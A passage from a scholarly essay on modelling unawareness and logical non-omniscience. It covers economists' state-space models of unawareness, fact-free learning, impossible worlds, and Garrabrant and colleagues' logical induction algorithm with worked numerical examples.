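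This last result is especially awkward for the computational account because real people know easy tautologies but not hard ones. In a state space, "if Jan is a leftist, then Jan is a leftist" is the same event as any theorem of arithmetic and as Peirce's law, which Pettigrew's student was testing with a truth table, so an agent cannot know one without knowing the others.

Dekel and colleagues attribute the problem to two assumptions in ordinary state spaces. The first is event sufficiency, meaning that if two sentences are true in the same states, the agent knows both or neither, and is aware of both or neither. Fagin and Halpern's lists violate this, since a list can contain one sentence and omit its logical equivalent. The second is that all states are real, meaning that every sentence is either true or false in every state and no state violates a tautology. Dekel and colleagues think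 this assumption is at least as natural to give up as the first, because a state in the agent's picture of the world shouldn't settle questions the agent has never thought of, and most economists have followed them.

Rathke (2023), in *On the state-space model of unawareness*, questions the theorem itself. He argues that any agent with real gaps in its awareness violates necessitation, so necessitation cannot be used against ordinary state spaces. He offers a revised version of necessitation that allows for such gaps.

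### Fritz and Lederman's defence of ordinary state spaces

Fritz and Lederman accept the proof but argue that the axioms needn't hold in every state. Some states in a model represent situations the analyst wants to describe, while others only represent what the agent can't rule out. For example, an economist modeling rational traders who doubt each other's rationality needs states in which the traders are irrational, but isn't predicting that they will be. Dekel and colleagues' own remedy includes states in which "A or not A" isn't true. If logic may fail in such states, it isn't obvious why the axioms of unawareness must hold there.

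They give a model with four states in which only state 1 represents a real situation. In state 1, the agent can't rule out any state. In each of the others, it knows exactly which state it is in. In each state, there are some states the agent can single out and others it can only treat as a group. The events it is aware of are those it can build from these pieces:

| Where the agent is | What it can single out | What it treats as a group |
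|---|---|---|
| State 1 | only state 1 | states 2, 3 and 4 |
| State 2 | states 1 and 2 | states 3 and 4 |
| State 3 | states 1 and 3 | states 2 and 4 |
| State 4 | states 1 and 4 | states 2 and 3 |

The agent can build the event {2} only in state 2, so "the agent is unaware of {2}" is the event {1, 3, 4}. In state 1 the agent can't build that event either, so it is unaware of being unaware, as AU introspection requires. It doesn't know {1, 3, 4}, because it can't rule out state 2, so KU introspection holds too. Plausibility also holds in state 1, and the agent knows Ω in every state. The one real state therefore satisfies every assumption of the theorem, yet the agent is still unaware of something there.

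This works because KU introspection fails in state 3, where the agent knows which state it is in and so knows that it is unaware of {2}. Fritz and Lederman argue that some such state is unavoidable. The axioms imply that an unaware agent doesn't know that it doesn't know of its unawareness. The usual way to represent this is to include a state that the agent can't rule out and in which it does know of its unawareness.

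They then prove a new impossibility result that needs only one state. They assume that anyone aware of "not A" is aware of A, and that anyone aware of "A and B" is aware of both A and B. Suppose an agent is aware of an event E. E is the same event as "E and Ω", so the agent is aware of Ω. Ω is the negation of the empty event, so the agent is also aware of the empty event. The empty event is the same as "the empty event and F" for any event F, so the agent is aware of every event.

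Whether this matters depends on what "aware" means. Fritz and Lederman distinguish attending to something, having the concepts to conceive of it, and being able to process a sentence about it. In the Sherlock Holmes story, Inspector Gregory has the concepts of dogs and barking and can easily process "the dog did nothing in the night-time", but he isn't attending to the fact. He would also have all the concepts in a very long tautology about the dog, but would be unable to process the sentence.

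Fritz and Lederman reject the assumption about "and" for attending and conceiving. Someone without the concept of a black hole can conceive of there being a sheep and there being no sheep. In a state space, this is the same impossible event as there being a black hole and there being no black hole, so the person can conceive of that event without being able to conceive of there being a black hole. Processing, by contrast, is a relation to sentences, and anyone who can process "A and B" can plausibly process A, although Fritz and Lederman mention possible exceptions. If they are right, ordinary state spaces can represent inattention and missing concepts but are likely to misrepresent computational unawareness.

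Attention also complicates the choice between the computational and language-based accounts, because many of the usual examples of unawareness look like inattention. The food inspector who suddenly suspects her test strips already had the concept of contamination, and the guest who hadn't thought of another tenant already knew what a tenant was. Both needed very little calculation to see what followed. A defender of the computational account can treat these cases as searches the agent had not carried out, but it is less clear how to describe them as a lack of concepts.

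### A model with one missing concept

In *Interactive Unawareness* (2004), Heifetz, Meier and Schipper developed a leading economic model of unawareness. They replace the single state space with several, ordered by how much each can express. Two spaces are enough to show how the model works.

Suppose a laboratory assistant can see whether a dish has penicillium mould on it, but has no concept of an antibiotic. The richer space has four states, covering whether there is mould on the dish and whether penicillium is an antibiotic. The poorer space has two, covering only the mould. A projection maps each state of the richer space to a state of the poorer one by erasing the part about antibiotics, so "mould, antibiotic" and "mould, not antibiotic" both project to "mould".

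| Space | State | "There is mould" | "Penicillium is an antibiotic" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Richer | mould, antibiotic | true | true |
| Richer | mould, not antibiotic | true | false |
| Richer | no mould, antibiotic | false | true |
| Richer | no mould, not antibiotic | false | false |
| Poorer | mould | true | no truth value |
| Poorer | no mould | false | no truth value |

An event in this model is a set of states in one space, together with all the states in richer spaces that project into it. "There is mould" therefore contains three states, one from the poorer space and two from the richer. "Penicillium is an antibiotic" contains two states from the richer space, and its negation contains the other two. Neither contains a state from the poorer space, because the claim is not defined there.

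The states the assistant considers possible are always in the poorer space. Even if the true state is "mould, antibiotic", she considers only "mould" possible. She knows an event if it contains every state she considers possible, and is aware of an event if those states belong to a space that can express it. She therefore knows that there is mould on the dish. She is unaware of the question of whether penicillium is an antibiotic, so she doesn't know the answer and doesn't know that she doesn't know it.

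She also knows that there is mould or there isn't, because that event contains all six states. She doesn't know that penicillium is an antibiotic or isn't, because that event contains only the four states of the richer space. This difference is why the theorem doesn't apply to the model. In the third step of the proof, the negation of KU(E) was Ω, which the agent had to know. Here, the negation of "she knows that she is unaware of antibiotics" is the set of four richer states, a tautology in terms she doesn't have. Necessitation holds for Ω but not for that set, so the last step of the proof fails.

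The assistant's ignorance has no other source. According to Schipper, an agent in these models knows every theorem it is aware of. It also knows everything that follows from what it knows, as long as the conclusion uses no atomic sentence missing from the premises. It never believes a falsehood, and whenever it knows something, it knows that it knows it. If Pettigrew's student were an agent of this kind, she would know that Peirce's law was true as soon as she understood "p" and "q", without drawing the table.

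Joseph Halpern and Leandro Rêgo proved that Fagin and Halpern's model could already express everything the new one can. According to Schipper, every model of the new type matches one of Fagin and Halpern's in which awareness depends only on atomic sentences and agents know what they are aware of, and vice versa, provided that the states an agent can't tell apart form separate groups. The economists had isolated the part of the logic of imperfect reasoners that involves no imperfect reasoning. This helps researchers because if a model predicts strange behaviour from its agents, the cause must be the missing concept, since the agents make no other mistakes.

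Adding credences shows what this implies about priors. Suppose the assistant, before looking at the dish, has credence 0.7 in mould and 0.3 in no mould. Then somebody explains antibiotics to her, and she has to divide her 0.7 between "mould, antibiotic" and "mould, not antibiotic". She could divide it into 0.6 and 0.1, or 0.01 and 0.69, and nothing in the poorer space favours either division. Reverse Bayesianism, a rule that preserves the ratios between old credences, would keep the total for mould at 0.7 without dividing it. So, as on de Canson's refinement view, there was no share for "mould, antibiotic" that she could have calculated beforehand.

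### Watson's missing theorem

Some economists do study ignorance that seems closer to a failure of reasoning. Galanis (2011), in *Unawareness of Theorems*, returns to Holmes and Watson, who want to know whether there was an intruder at the stable. The dog didn't bark, and both men could have noticed. Holmes infers that there was no intruder. Watson never considers the dog, so he is also unaware of the theorem that no barking implies no intruder. If Holmes mentions the dog, Watson can answer the question, though he already understood it and the information was already available to him.

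Watson also wrongly concludes that Holmes doesn't know the answer. Galanis shows that the earlier models have trouble with this mistake. Suppose there was no intruder. If the dog was silent, Holmes knows there was no intruder, but if it barked for some other reason, he doesn't know. Watson's poorer space leaves out the dog, so both states project to the same state there, "no intruder". That space can't copy Holmes's knowledge from the richer one, because he knows in only one of the two states. Galanis instead gives each space its own description of what Holmes knows, and in Watson's space Holmes doesn't know.

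Watson is missing the question "did the dog bark?", but despite the title, he hasn't failed to compute anything. Galanis insists that Watson makes no mistake within the limits of his awareness. Galanis considers allowing agents to have false beliefs instead, but objects that this would let in all sorts of errors, including errors of arithmetic. So the model is still about agents who reason perfectly with too few concepts. It also shows that a missing concept can look just like a missed inference, because adding the concept lets the agent answer an old question without any new observation.

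### Fact-free learning

*Fact-Free Learning* (Aragones, Gilboa and colleagues, 2005) explains computationally how someone can learn without new facts. In its example, Ann thinks that Russia might well start a war with a Western country. Bob asks her to name wars between democracies. She suggests England and the United States in 1812, but he sets colonial wars aside. She can't think of another, and decides that Russia may not be so dangerous. Bob has pointed out a pattern in what she already knew, without telling her any new facts.

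Ann probably missed the pattern because she had never sorted wars by the type of government involved. But Aragones and colleagues argue that people also miss patterns among variables they are fully aware of. Their example is an economist who wants to predict growth from a few of the variables in a large table of data about countries. She measures how well a set of variables predicts growth by R², the share of the variation in growth that they account for. If she has 100 variables and wants the best 13, there are about 7 × 10¹⁵ sets to try, which would take more than 22 years at ten million regressions a second.

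There might be a better method than trying every set, so Aragones and colleagues prove a general result. For any R² above 0, deciding whether some set of at most *k* variables reaches it is NP-complete. A proposed set is quick to check, but no known method of finding one stays fast as the table grows. A method that did would also give fast solutions to every other problem whose answers are quick to check.

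The proof turns a puzzle called exact cover, which computer scientists already knew to be NP-complete, into a regression. You have a set and a list of its subsets, and want to choose subsets that together contain each element exactly once. With the set {1, 2, 3} and the subsets {1, 2}, {3} and {2, 3}, for example, you should choose the first two. To build the data:

1. Make a row for each element, and let the variable you want to predict be 1 in every row.
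2. For each subset, make a variable X that is 1 in the rows of its elements and 0 in the other elements' rows, and a partner Z that is 0 in all these rows.
3. For each subset, add a row in which its own X and Z are 1 and all the other Xs and Zs are 0.

The rows in step 3 mean that a perfect fit needs at least one variable from every pair. If you may use only as many variables as there are subsets, you have to take exactly one from each pair, with a coefficient of 1. The Xs you take must then add up to 1 in each element's row, so their subsets contain each element exactly once. A fast way to find the best regression would therefore also solve the puzzle. Adding rows that none of the variables can help to predict extends the result to imperfect fits. Another set of rows, with all the signs reversed, gives every variable an average of 0, so the regression needs no constant term.

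The economist in this example has every concept she needs. She can state any of the 7 × 10¹⁵ hypotheses and test it in a moment. Yet if a colleague suggests the best 13 variables, she may be as surprised as Ann was. Aragones and colleagues say that complexity explains fact-free learning "alongside unawareness", so they treat the two as separate causes. A defender of the computational account would say that the economist was unaware of the best hypothesis because of this complexity.

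Her case also differs from that of the distant digit of pi. Confirming the 87,653rd digit takes about as much work as finding it, whereas a good hypothesis can be hard to find and easy to check. The Thue–Morse rule is a small-scale example, since anyone who has heard it can test it against eight bits in a minute. If conceiving a hypothesis is a logical discovery, it is often more like solving a puzzle than calculating a digit.

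Aragones and colleagues also expect the starting point of a search to matter, as it does in Ullman's model of children's learning. Someone who improves a regression by swapping one or two variables at a time can search for a very long time and still get stuck on a set that no small change improves, even though a completely different set would do better.

Aragones and colleagues consider their work compatible with models that treat the result of a computation as new evidence. In such a model, Ann starts with some probability that democracies rarely fight each other, and updates it when she checks. But she would have needed that probability before Bob raised the question, which is the same difficulty that faces the similar defence of conditionalisation in Einstein's case.

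Grant and Quiggin (2006), in *Learning and Discovery*, try to bring the two kinds of ignorance into one model. They compare the economist with an observer who has the same data and unlimited reasoning ability. The observer can formulate every hypothesis about how the data arose, so fact-free learning is impossible for the observer. In another example, a physicist fires electrons at a metal sheet and expects them either to pass through or to be absorbed. The experiment produces gamma rays instead, a possibility the physicist had not considered. Grant and Quiggin model both discoveries by giving the agent a coarser version of the observer's state space.

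They suggest that we can think of the observer as having the beliefs the agent would have if its reasoning were unlimited. Yet they also give the observer a language that can express propositions unavailable to the agent. This language adds nothing in the case of the economist, who can already state every regression, but when an agent lacks a concept, it supplies what the language-based account says was missing. It is then unclear whether the observer's beliefs are still those the agent would reach through unlimited reasoning alone.

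### Adding impossible worlds

Lipman (1999), in *Decision Theory without Logical Omniscience*, represents failures to compute by giving the agent extra states. In his example, a person chooses between $100 and a box. The box is empty if the 10,000th digit of the square root of 2 is a 1, and contains $200 otherwise. Suppose the digit is not a 1. The box then contains $200 in every logically consistent state, so a standard theory predicts that any rational person will take the box. Lipman thinks it is obvious that a real person might be unsure.

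To represent this doubt, we need a state in which the digit is a 1. Philosophers call such a state an impossible possible world, because it is logically impossible but the agent considers it possible. If a person who cares only about the average payout would pay up to $180 for the box, we can represent them as giving a total credence of 0.1 to worlds in which the digit is a 1, since 0.9 × $200 is $180.

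Lipman sees three problems with adding all these worlds at the start. First, decision theorists usually assume that the agent can rank every possible bet on the states. If each of the first 10,000 digits could be anything, and the agent could bet on any of them, there would be at least 100,000 states, and a theory of limited reasoners would require them to compare vastly more bets. Second, some of the worlds are peculiar, such as one in which multiplication works normally except that 200 times 1 isn't 200. Third, the usual theory relies on what the agent would prefer after learning various things, but nobody has sensible preferences about what to do after learning that envelope A contains $10 more than B, B $10 more than C, and C $10 more than A.

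Lipman solves this by starting from the agent's choices, given only consistent information, and adding whatever impossible worlds are needed to represent them. If the agent takes the $100, the representation must include a world in which the box is empty. This approach also avoids the common complaint that, in theories of limited reasoning, deciding how best to use that reasoning may be harder than the original problem. Lipman's agent doesn't have to solve such a problem, because the impossible worlds only describe what it chooses. Leonard Savage, whose theory Lipman was extending, had wondered in 1967 whether any such extension would lead to paradox, "as I am inclined to believe but am unable to demonstrate".

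Lipman's agent can read the description of the box and knows which digit it would need to work out. More recent work deals with possibilities that an agent hasn't explored. *Bounded Rationality with Subjective Evaluations* (2026) considers an agent that follows a tree of choices only part of the way and estimates the value of each branch where it stopped. Chess programs do something similar when they score a position without playing out the game. The estimate covers everything further along the branch, so the agent doesn't have to list what it might find there.

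### A hypothesis the agent could have put together

The laboratory assistant's states omit a question that she lacks the concept to ask. The states of the person choosing the box contradict arithmetic because that person hasn't worked out the answer to a question they understand. Both kinds of ignorance exist on either account. The accounts differ over people who could have put a hypothesis together from concepts they already had, but didn't.

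The agent watching the device could be such a case. Suppose it has known for years what binary digits and odd numbers are. If we build the economists' model from those concepts, the agent is aware of every combination of them, including the Thue–Morse rule. So it must already have had a credence in the rule and updated it correctly on the eight bits. Its surprise on hearing the rule would be a mistake in reasoning, which the model excludes.

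Atomic sentences can be whole statements, so we could also apply the model by treating "the device follows the Thue–Morse rule" as a single atomic sentence and leaving it out of the agent's space. We could likewise leave out "the test strips are contaminated" for the food inspector, even though she understands both strips and contamination. The model then correctly describes her as not having had the idea. But her prior covers only the poorer space, so it doesn't determine how probable contamination was. This seems wrong if she knew roughly how often test strips go bad, because she could have worked out a figure from that.

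The economists' model can therefore describe a person who could have constructed the hypothesis in two ways. Either she was aware of it and already had the right credence, or she was unaware of it and her prior implied no particular credence. According to the computational account, she was unaware of it, but her prior still implied a credence.

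## The growing pool of traders in logical induction

The economists' agents finish all their reasoning at once, so their models cannot show how a credence might follow from an agent's starting point before the agent has worked it out. Logical induction can show this. Garrabrant and colleagues designed it for an agent that prices the sentences of a formal language, revises the prices every day, and uses more ways of reasoning over time. The agent's language never changes and one program determines everything it does, so if the computational account is right about any agent, it should be right about this one.

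### Sentences as shares

A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. The agent must buy and sell shares at the prices it posts, so a price of 75 cents represents a credence of 0.75. Garrabrant and colleagues use a weaker standard than the usual Dutch book argument. Their agent may lose some bets, but no efficient strategy should win an unlimited amount from it while risking only a limited amount.

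"Logical Induction" describes the agent's prices as a spreadsheet with a row for each sentence and a column for each day. This separates what the agent has worked out from what it could work out. Most people know immediately that 1 + 1 is even, but they have to count the 1s in a long sum. If the agent has to count them too, the spreadsheet records the price it gave to "this sum is even" before it counted.

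The deductive process is a slow source of proved sentences. By each day it has produced a finite set of them, and it never retracts one. For example, its output by day *n* might be every theorem with a proof of at most *n* characters in Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. Garrabrant and colleagues compare the process to mathematicians submitting machine-checked proofs to a shared database. A good agent prices a sentence accurately long before the process proves it.

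A trader is a program that takes the number of the day and produces a rule for how many shares to buy or sell at any given prices. It can run longer on later days, but its running time can't grow faster than some fixed power of the day number. A trader might compare the price of a sentence with the price of its double negation, then buy whichever is cheaper and sell the other. This makes money whenever the two prices differ, even if the program contains no information about whether the sentence is true.

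A small change in prices must lead to only a small change in a trader's order. The sentence "today's price for this sentence is below 50 cents" shows why. A share in it is worth $1 if the price is below 50 cents and nothing otherwise, so a trader that bought below 50 cents and sold at any other price would profit whatever price the agent chose. If the trader's orders must change continuously as it switches from buying to selling, there is some price at which it does neither, and the agent can choose that price.

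### When a trader exploits the prices

A theory strong enough for arithmetic leaves some sentences neither proved nor refuted, so some shares never pay out, and payouts alone can't measure a trader's profit. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore value a trader's holdings in many worlds at once. A world assigns "true" or "false" to every sentence, and it is plausible on day *n* if it follows the rules for words like "and" and "not" and makes every theorem proved so far true. A trader exploits the prices if the value of its cash and shares, over all days and all plausible worlds, has a lower limit but no upper limit.

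Suppose the agent always sells "1 + 1 = 2" for 50 cents, and a trader buys one share a day. Until the proof appears, the trader's possible loss grows by 50 cents a day. After that, every share is certain to be worth $1, so the trader gains 50 cents a day forever. The trader thus exploits the agent while risking only what it spent before the proof.

A trader can also exploit the agent with shares that never pay out. Suppose a theory proves "A or B" but neither A nor B, and a trader spends $5 on ten shares of A at 20 cents each and ten of B at 30 cents each. Once "A or B" is proved, the shares are together worth at least $10 in every plausible world, and the trader can repeat the purchase as long as the prices stay the same.

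The logical induction criterion is that no efficient trader exploits the prices. A logical inductor is a computable sequence of prices that meets this criterion for a given deductive process.

Under this criterion, the price of every sentence must converge, because if a price went up and down by a substantial amount for ever, a trader could keep buying low and selling high. The inductor must also learn to price some provable sentences correctly before their proofs arrive. Suppose a slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, although no proof covers all inputs at once. The sentence "the output on input *n* is 0, 1 or 2" is easy to write down for each *n*, but its proof may take years to arrive. If the inductor kept pricing these sentences below 99 cents, a trader could buy one, wait for the proof, and then buy another. So for large enough *n*, the inductor must price the *n*th sentence close to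 $1 by day *n*, however long the proof will take. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to G. H. Hardy coming to trust Ramanujan's unproved formulas after checking enough of them.

### Three routines that set the prices

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that some computable prices satisfy the criterion, and their proof gives an algorithm that produces them.

The algorithm uses a numbered list of all efficient traders, made by pairing every possible program with every time limit of the permitted kind. A program that hasn't produced a valid order when its time runs out makes no trade that day. Every efficient trader appears at least once, in an order that depends on how one numbers the programs. Three routines turn this list into prices.

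TradingFirm merges the traders into one. It ignores trader *k* until day *k*, so it handles at most *n* traders on day *n*. It makes a copy of each trader for every whole-dollar budget *b*, and multiplies the copy's orders by a weight of 2^(−*k*−*b*). The copy of trader 3 with a $1 budget therefore has a weight of 1/16, and the copy with a $2 budget has a weight of 1/32. The weights of all the copies add up to 1.

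Budgeter stops each copy from losing more than its budget. If the copy has already lost the whole budget in some plausible world, it may not trade again. Otherwise, Budgeter shrinks any order that could push the loss past the budget. Suppose a copy with a budget of $2 has lost $1.50 in some world, and its next order could lose another $2 there. Only 50 cents of the budget is left in that world, so Budgeter cuts the order to a quarter of its size. TradingFirm needs copies with different budgets because nobody knows in advance how much a successful trader might lose before it starts to win.

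MarketMaker takes the firm's combined order and sets prices at which that order can gain at most 2^(−*n*) dollars on day *n*, whichever sentences are true. The proof that such prices exist uses a rule that raises the price of every sentence the firm would buy and lowers the price of every sentence it would sell, keeping all prices between $0 and $1. Because the firm's orders change continuously with the prices, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that this rule leaves at least one set of prices unchanged. At those prices, the firm buys only sentences priced at $1 and sells only sentences priced at $0, and neither kind of trade can make a profit. MarketMaker finds a close enough approximation to those prices by trying one set of fractions after another.

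The firm's total gain is therefore always less than 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + ..., or $1. Suppose that trader *k* exploited the prices. A copy of it with some budget *b* would exploit them too. The firm would receive a fixed fraction, 2^(−*k*−*b*), of that copy's unlimited winnings, and the firm's other copies together could lose at most $2. The firm's gains would then be unlimited, which contradicts the $1 limit. So no trader on the list, which includes every efficient trader, exploits the prices.

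Garrabrant and colleagues don't intend anyone to run the algorithm, which is far too slow to be practical. Users also can't direct it at a particular question, such as Goldbach's conjecture.

### A market with three traders

A simplified version shows how the price changes when a trader joins. It leaves out the budgets and has only one sentence to trade on, which says that the 87,653rd digit of pi is even. Each trader has a weight *w* and a target *t*, and orders *w*(*t* − *p*) shares when the price is *p*. It therefore buys when the price is below its target and sells when the price is above it.

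Traders 1 and 2 have a target of 0.5, because about half of all digits are even. Trader 3 runs a calculation that suggests the digit is even, so its target is 0.9. Their weights are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Each day, we look for the price at which their orders cancel out.

| Day | Active traders | Orders that must cancel out | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | ½(0.5 − *p*) = 0 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1 and 2 | ½(0.5 − *p*) + ¼(0.5 − *p*) = 0 | 0.50 |
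| 3 | 1, 2 and 3 | ½(0.5 − *p*) + ¼(0.5 − *p*) + ⅛(0.9 − *p*) = 0 | 0.557 |

On day 3, the equation simplifies to 0.4875 = 0.875*p*, which gives a price of about 0.557. At that price, trader 3 buys about 0.043 shares, two thirds from trader 1 and one third from trader 2.

Trader 3 was on the list from the beginning, with its weight, target and starting day already fixed. The pool of active traders grows according to a timetable, and the algorithm never adds anything to the list. To someone watching only the price, the agent would seem to have thought of something, because the price stays at 0.50 for two days and then rises although nobody has proved a theorem or observed anything. Garrabrant and colleagues put "invent" in quotation marks when they write that logical inductors invent theories, because the method goes through every efficient way of detecting patterns.

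The timetable also doesn't depend on what has happened. Trader 3 would have joined on day 3 whatever the earlier prices had been, whereas the food inspector suspected her test strips because five positive results in a row were so surprising.

The computational account is right about this small market. You could have let in all three traders on day 1 and calculated 0.557 immediately, so the earlier price of 0.50 came from an unfinished calculation. In Perfors's terms, the full list of traders is like a latent hypothesis space, and the active traders are like an explicit one. But the real list never ends, so there is no day by which every trader has joined and no finished calculation that gives the right price.

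### Sentences that have a price

Three things grow in a logical inductor: the set of sentences priced above 0, the pool of active traders, and the set of proved theorems. If the inductor models awareness growth, one of these should correspond to the hypotheses the agent has conceived.

The priced sentences are the most natural candidate. The algorithm produces a finite list of prices each day and gives every sentence not on the list a price of 0. MarketMaker can give a sentence a price above 0 only if the firm's strategy for that day involves trading it. If no active trader trades "the device follows the Thue–Morse rule", that sentence has a price of 0. Its negation is a separate sentence, which also has a price of 0 if no active trader trades it.

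These two zeros resemble a test for unawareness that Schipper, in *Awareness-Dependent Subjective Expected Utility*, derives from a person's choices. A referee had asked whether unawareness differed from assigning something probability 0. Schipper calls an event null for a person if changing what they would get in that event doesn't affect their preferences. If you are certain that an event won't happen, the event is null for you but its negation isn't, whereas if you are unaware of the event, both are null.

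Schipper's example is a person buying a firm under a long contract. A costly lawsuit may be coming, and three versions of the contract treat it differently:

- In contract 1, the buyer pays for the lawsuit.
- In contract 2, the seller pays for it.
- In contract 3, the seller pays for it, but the buyer owes the seller compensation if there is no lawsuit.

A buyer certain of no lawsuit is indifferent between contracts 1 and 2 but dislikes contract 3. A buyer certain of a lawsuit is indifferent between contracts 2 and 3 but dislikes contract 1. Only a buyer who has never thought about a lawsuit is indifferent among all three. That buyer would even accept a contract with both burdensome clauses, which would cost them money whatever happened.

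A logical inductor makes a similar mistake with a sentence that isn't on its list. It prices shares in the sentence and shares in its negation at $0, although one share of each, together, is certain to be worth $1. No active trader ever collects this dollar, because its strategy would have to trade in the sentence, and MarketMaker would then have to set a proper price. Schipper considers a similar complication, in which people read the small print of every contract before choosing. Their choices then reveal much less about what they were unaware of, because the offer can make them aware of it.

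The list of prices can also handle the cases that the economists' model had trouble with. It can include A and B as separate sentences without including "A and B", so it can represent an agent that has all the parts of a hypothesis but hasn't put them together.

But the match with awareness isn't exact. In Schipper's model, anyone who is unaware of an event is unaware of its negation too, whereas a logical inductor might price a sentence at 0.6 while its negation is missing from the list. The list of prices is closer to a looser notion that Schipper attributes to the economists David Ahn and Haluk Ergin, in which a person may have foreseen the negation of a "completely unforeseen" event. A sentence and its negation can also both be on the list at a price of 0, if the only active traders that deal in them always want to sell. Schipper's test would count the agent as unaware of them, although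 it has considered both sentences and priced them badly. A sentence can also drop off the list if no active trader deals in it the next day, but a sentence and its negation can't both keep dropping off for ever, because their prices must eventually add up to nearly $1.

A price of 0 is also a questionable way to represent unawareness. Schipper shows that an economist can always describe an unaware person by giving probability 0 to everything the person hasn't thought of, and that this predicts the same choices. He objects that these zeros couldn't be the person's own beliefs, because nobody could think "I give this event probability 0 because I am unaware of it" without thinking of the event. He prefers to leave the probability undefined. Similarly, the zeros in the spreadsheet are just a convention for reading blank cells.

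The criterion doesn't require blank cells, which come from how Garrabrant and colleagues chose to write down an agent's beliefs. According to *what are universal inductors again*, a post about a related construction, universal inductors have a full probability distribution over worlds at every stage, and each corresponds to a logical inductor whose list of prices isn't finite. Such an agent has a price for every sentence from the start but still has a great deal to work out.

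### Traders that have joined

Adding a new trader is more like having a new idea than adding a new sentence to the list is. In West's example about beef, one person gives another no new facts, only a way of getting from the facts to a conclusion. Similarly, a new trader can change the price of a sentence that has long been on the list.

Garrabrant and colleagues point out that their method isn't limited to mathematics. The sentences could describe pixels in a webcam image, with a deductive process that reports what the camera records, so they could also describe the bits from the device. One possible trader buys "bit *n* is a 1" whenever *n* has an odd number of 1s in binary, and sells it otherwise. Once this trader has enough influence, it raises the price of "bit 8 is a 1", and the inductor will bet as if it had thought of the Thue–Morse rule.

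Yet this trader never trades the sentence "the device follows the Thue–Morse rule", which may still be missing from the list. Conversely, another trader might buy that sentence every day for a tenth of a cent without ever connecting it to the bits. The sentence would then have a price, but the rule would not affect the inductor's predictions of what the device prints. People usually become able to state a hypothesis and to use it at about the same time, but a logical inductor can gain either ability without the other.

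Many traders don't correspond to a hypothesis. One might buy a sentence and its negation whenever their combined price is below $1, whether the sentence is about prime numbers or a webcam. Garrabrant and colleagues consider this a strength of their method. In Solomonoff's theory of induction, which their work builds on, every expert is a program that predicts all the observations, so adding an expert adds a hypothesis. But a trader can correct one small inconsistency in the prices and do nothing else.

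The day a trader joins is also a poor guide to when it begins to have a noticeable influence on the price, which might be years later. Suppose there are ten traders with weights 1/2, 1/4 and so on down to 1/1024, and that the first nine have a target of 0.5. If trader 10 joins on day 10 with a target of 0.9, the price rises from 0.5 to only about 0.5004. In the full algorithm, its weight would never increase, but it could place larger orders after making money elsewhere. If it ordered 1,023 times as many shares, the price would rise to 0.70. The trader would then be buying about 205 shares at 70 cents, and Budgeter would allow this only if the trader could afford to lose about $143.

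It is hard to say when the inductor becomes aware of an idea, even if you can see the whole algorithm. We could say it happens when a trader that uses the idea acquires real influence, but influence is a matter of degree and depends on what all the other traders do. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues admit in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) that the way their inductor updates its beliefs is "not very transparent".

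### Theorems already proved

The output of the deductive process is the least promising candidate, because an agent can conceive of a sentence long before anyone proves it. A logical inductor can price Goldbach's conjecture without a proof either way, and its main attraction is that its prices can become accurate before the proofs arrive. It can also fail to price a theorem that the deductive process has already proved. If no active trader deals in the theorem, it isn't on the list of priced sentences, and its price that day defaults to 0.

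This happens because the algorithm uses the theorems only indirectly. MarketMaker doesn't use them at all. Budgeter uses them to find out which worlds are still plausible, and so how much each trader can afford to lose. A proof that makes a trader's shares more valuable lets the trader place larger orders, which then move the prices.

New theorems are a better model of Einstein's discovery that general relativity implied the drift in Mercury's orbit. In a logical inductor, the implication would be a sentence that could have a price well before it was proved, and the proof would confirm or correct that price. Earman's student had never heard of general relativity, and giving her a proof about it would not explain how she came to think of the theory.

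So none of the three does everything we want from awareness. Blank rows in the spreadsheet are like hypotheses that nobody has stated, and traders yet to join are like ways of thinking that nobody has tried. The traders matter more for the computational account because they do the reasoning. But the account also needs a credence that was determined before they reasoned, which we still have to find.

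### Are the limiting prices a prior?

Once we have chosen the list of traders, the deductive process and the order in which MarketMaker tries its fractions, the algorithm determines the price of every sentence on every future day, including sentences that no active trader deals in yet. In that sense, the inductor already has prices for those sentences. But a sentence's price on day 100 may be very different from its price on day 1,000. The obvious way to pick a single price is to use the limiting price, which the sentence's price approaches as the days go on.

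The limiting prices do have several features a good prior should have. They exist for every sentence and obey the laws of probability. They are above 0 for any sentence the theory doesn't refute, and below 1 for any sentence it doesn't prove. They also give a probability above 0 to patterns that nobody has thought of, if a program can print them. Garrabrant and colleagues prove this for a language that includes an endless series of bits about which the theory implies nothing. The limiting price of any finite string of these bits is at least some fixed fraction of its probability under a universal prior, which favours strings that short programs can produce. Every sequence that a program can print, including the Thue–Morse sequence, therefore has a limiting probability above 0. If you conditionalised on the device's eight bits, the probability of the rule would rise, as it did for the agent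 with the recipe.

One difficulty is that the limiting prices depend on arbitrary choices. In the small market, suppose we move the trader with a target of 0.9 to the top of the list and give it the weight of 1/2. The same three traders then produce a price of about 0.73 instead of 0.557. In the full algorithm, this arbitrariness disappears for sentences that the theory proves or refutes, since every inductor eventually prices these close to $1 or $0. It can remain for all other sentences, including every claim about the device, because the theory implies nothing about the device's bits. We also chose weights in the recipe for the device's rules, but we stipulated that those weights described the agent, whereas nobody has suggested that a human being has a numbered list of all efficient traders.

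The criterion doesn't determine which inductor to choose. For example, it doesn't constrain the prices on any particular day. You could replace an inductor's prices for the first million days with arbitrary ones and still have a logical inductor, since no trader can win an unlimited amount in a million days. Averaging several inductors doesn't help either. *The set of Logical Inductors is not Convex*, another post, gives an example with a weak inductor and a strong one. For a series of hard sentences, the weak inductor's prices approach 1/2, while the strong one's approach 1 for the true sentences and 0 for the false ones. Their average is then close to 3/4 for true sentences and 1/4 for false ones. A trader that buys near 3/4 and sells near 1/4 eventually wins every time, so the average is not a logical inductor.

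A more basic difficulty is that a prior should come before the evidence. A logical inductor's evidence consists of proofs, and the limiting prices already reflect all of them. The limiting price of "the 87,653rd digit of pi is even" is either 0 or 1. If that was the agent's credence all along, it was already certain of the right answer when it offered even odds. The limiting prices would be a reasonable prior for someone who knew all of mathematics and had never looked at the world, but a person who thinks of a new hypothesis needs to know how much credence to give it now, before most of the relevant mathematics has been done.

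You could treat the limiting prices as the idealised verdict West had in mind, and each day's prices as estimates of it, but this would describe where the agent's reasoning leads and give up the claim that the agent started with the credence. The reading does fit the way logical inductors behave, since their prices come to agree with their expected later prices.

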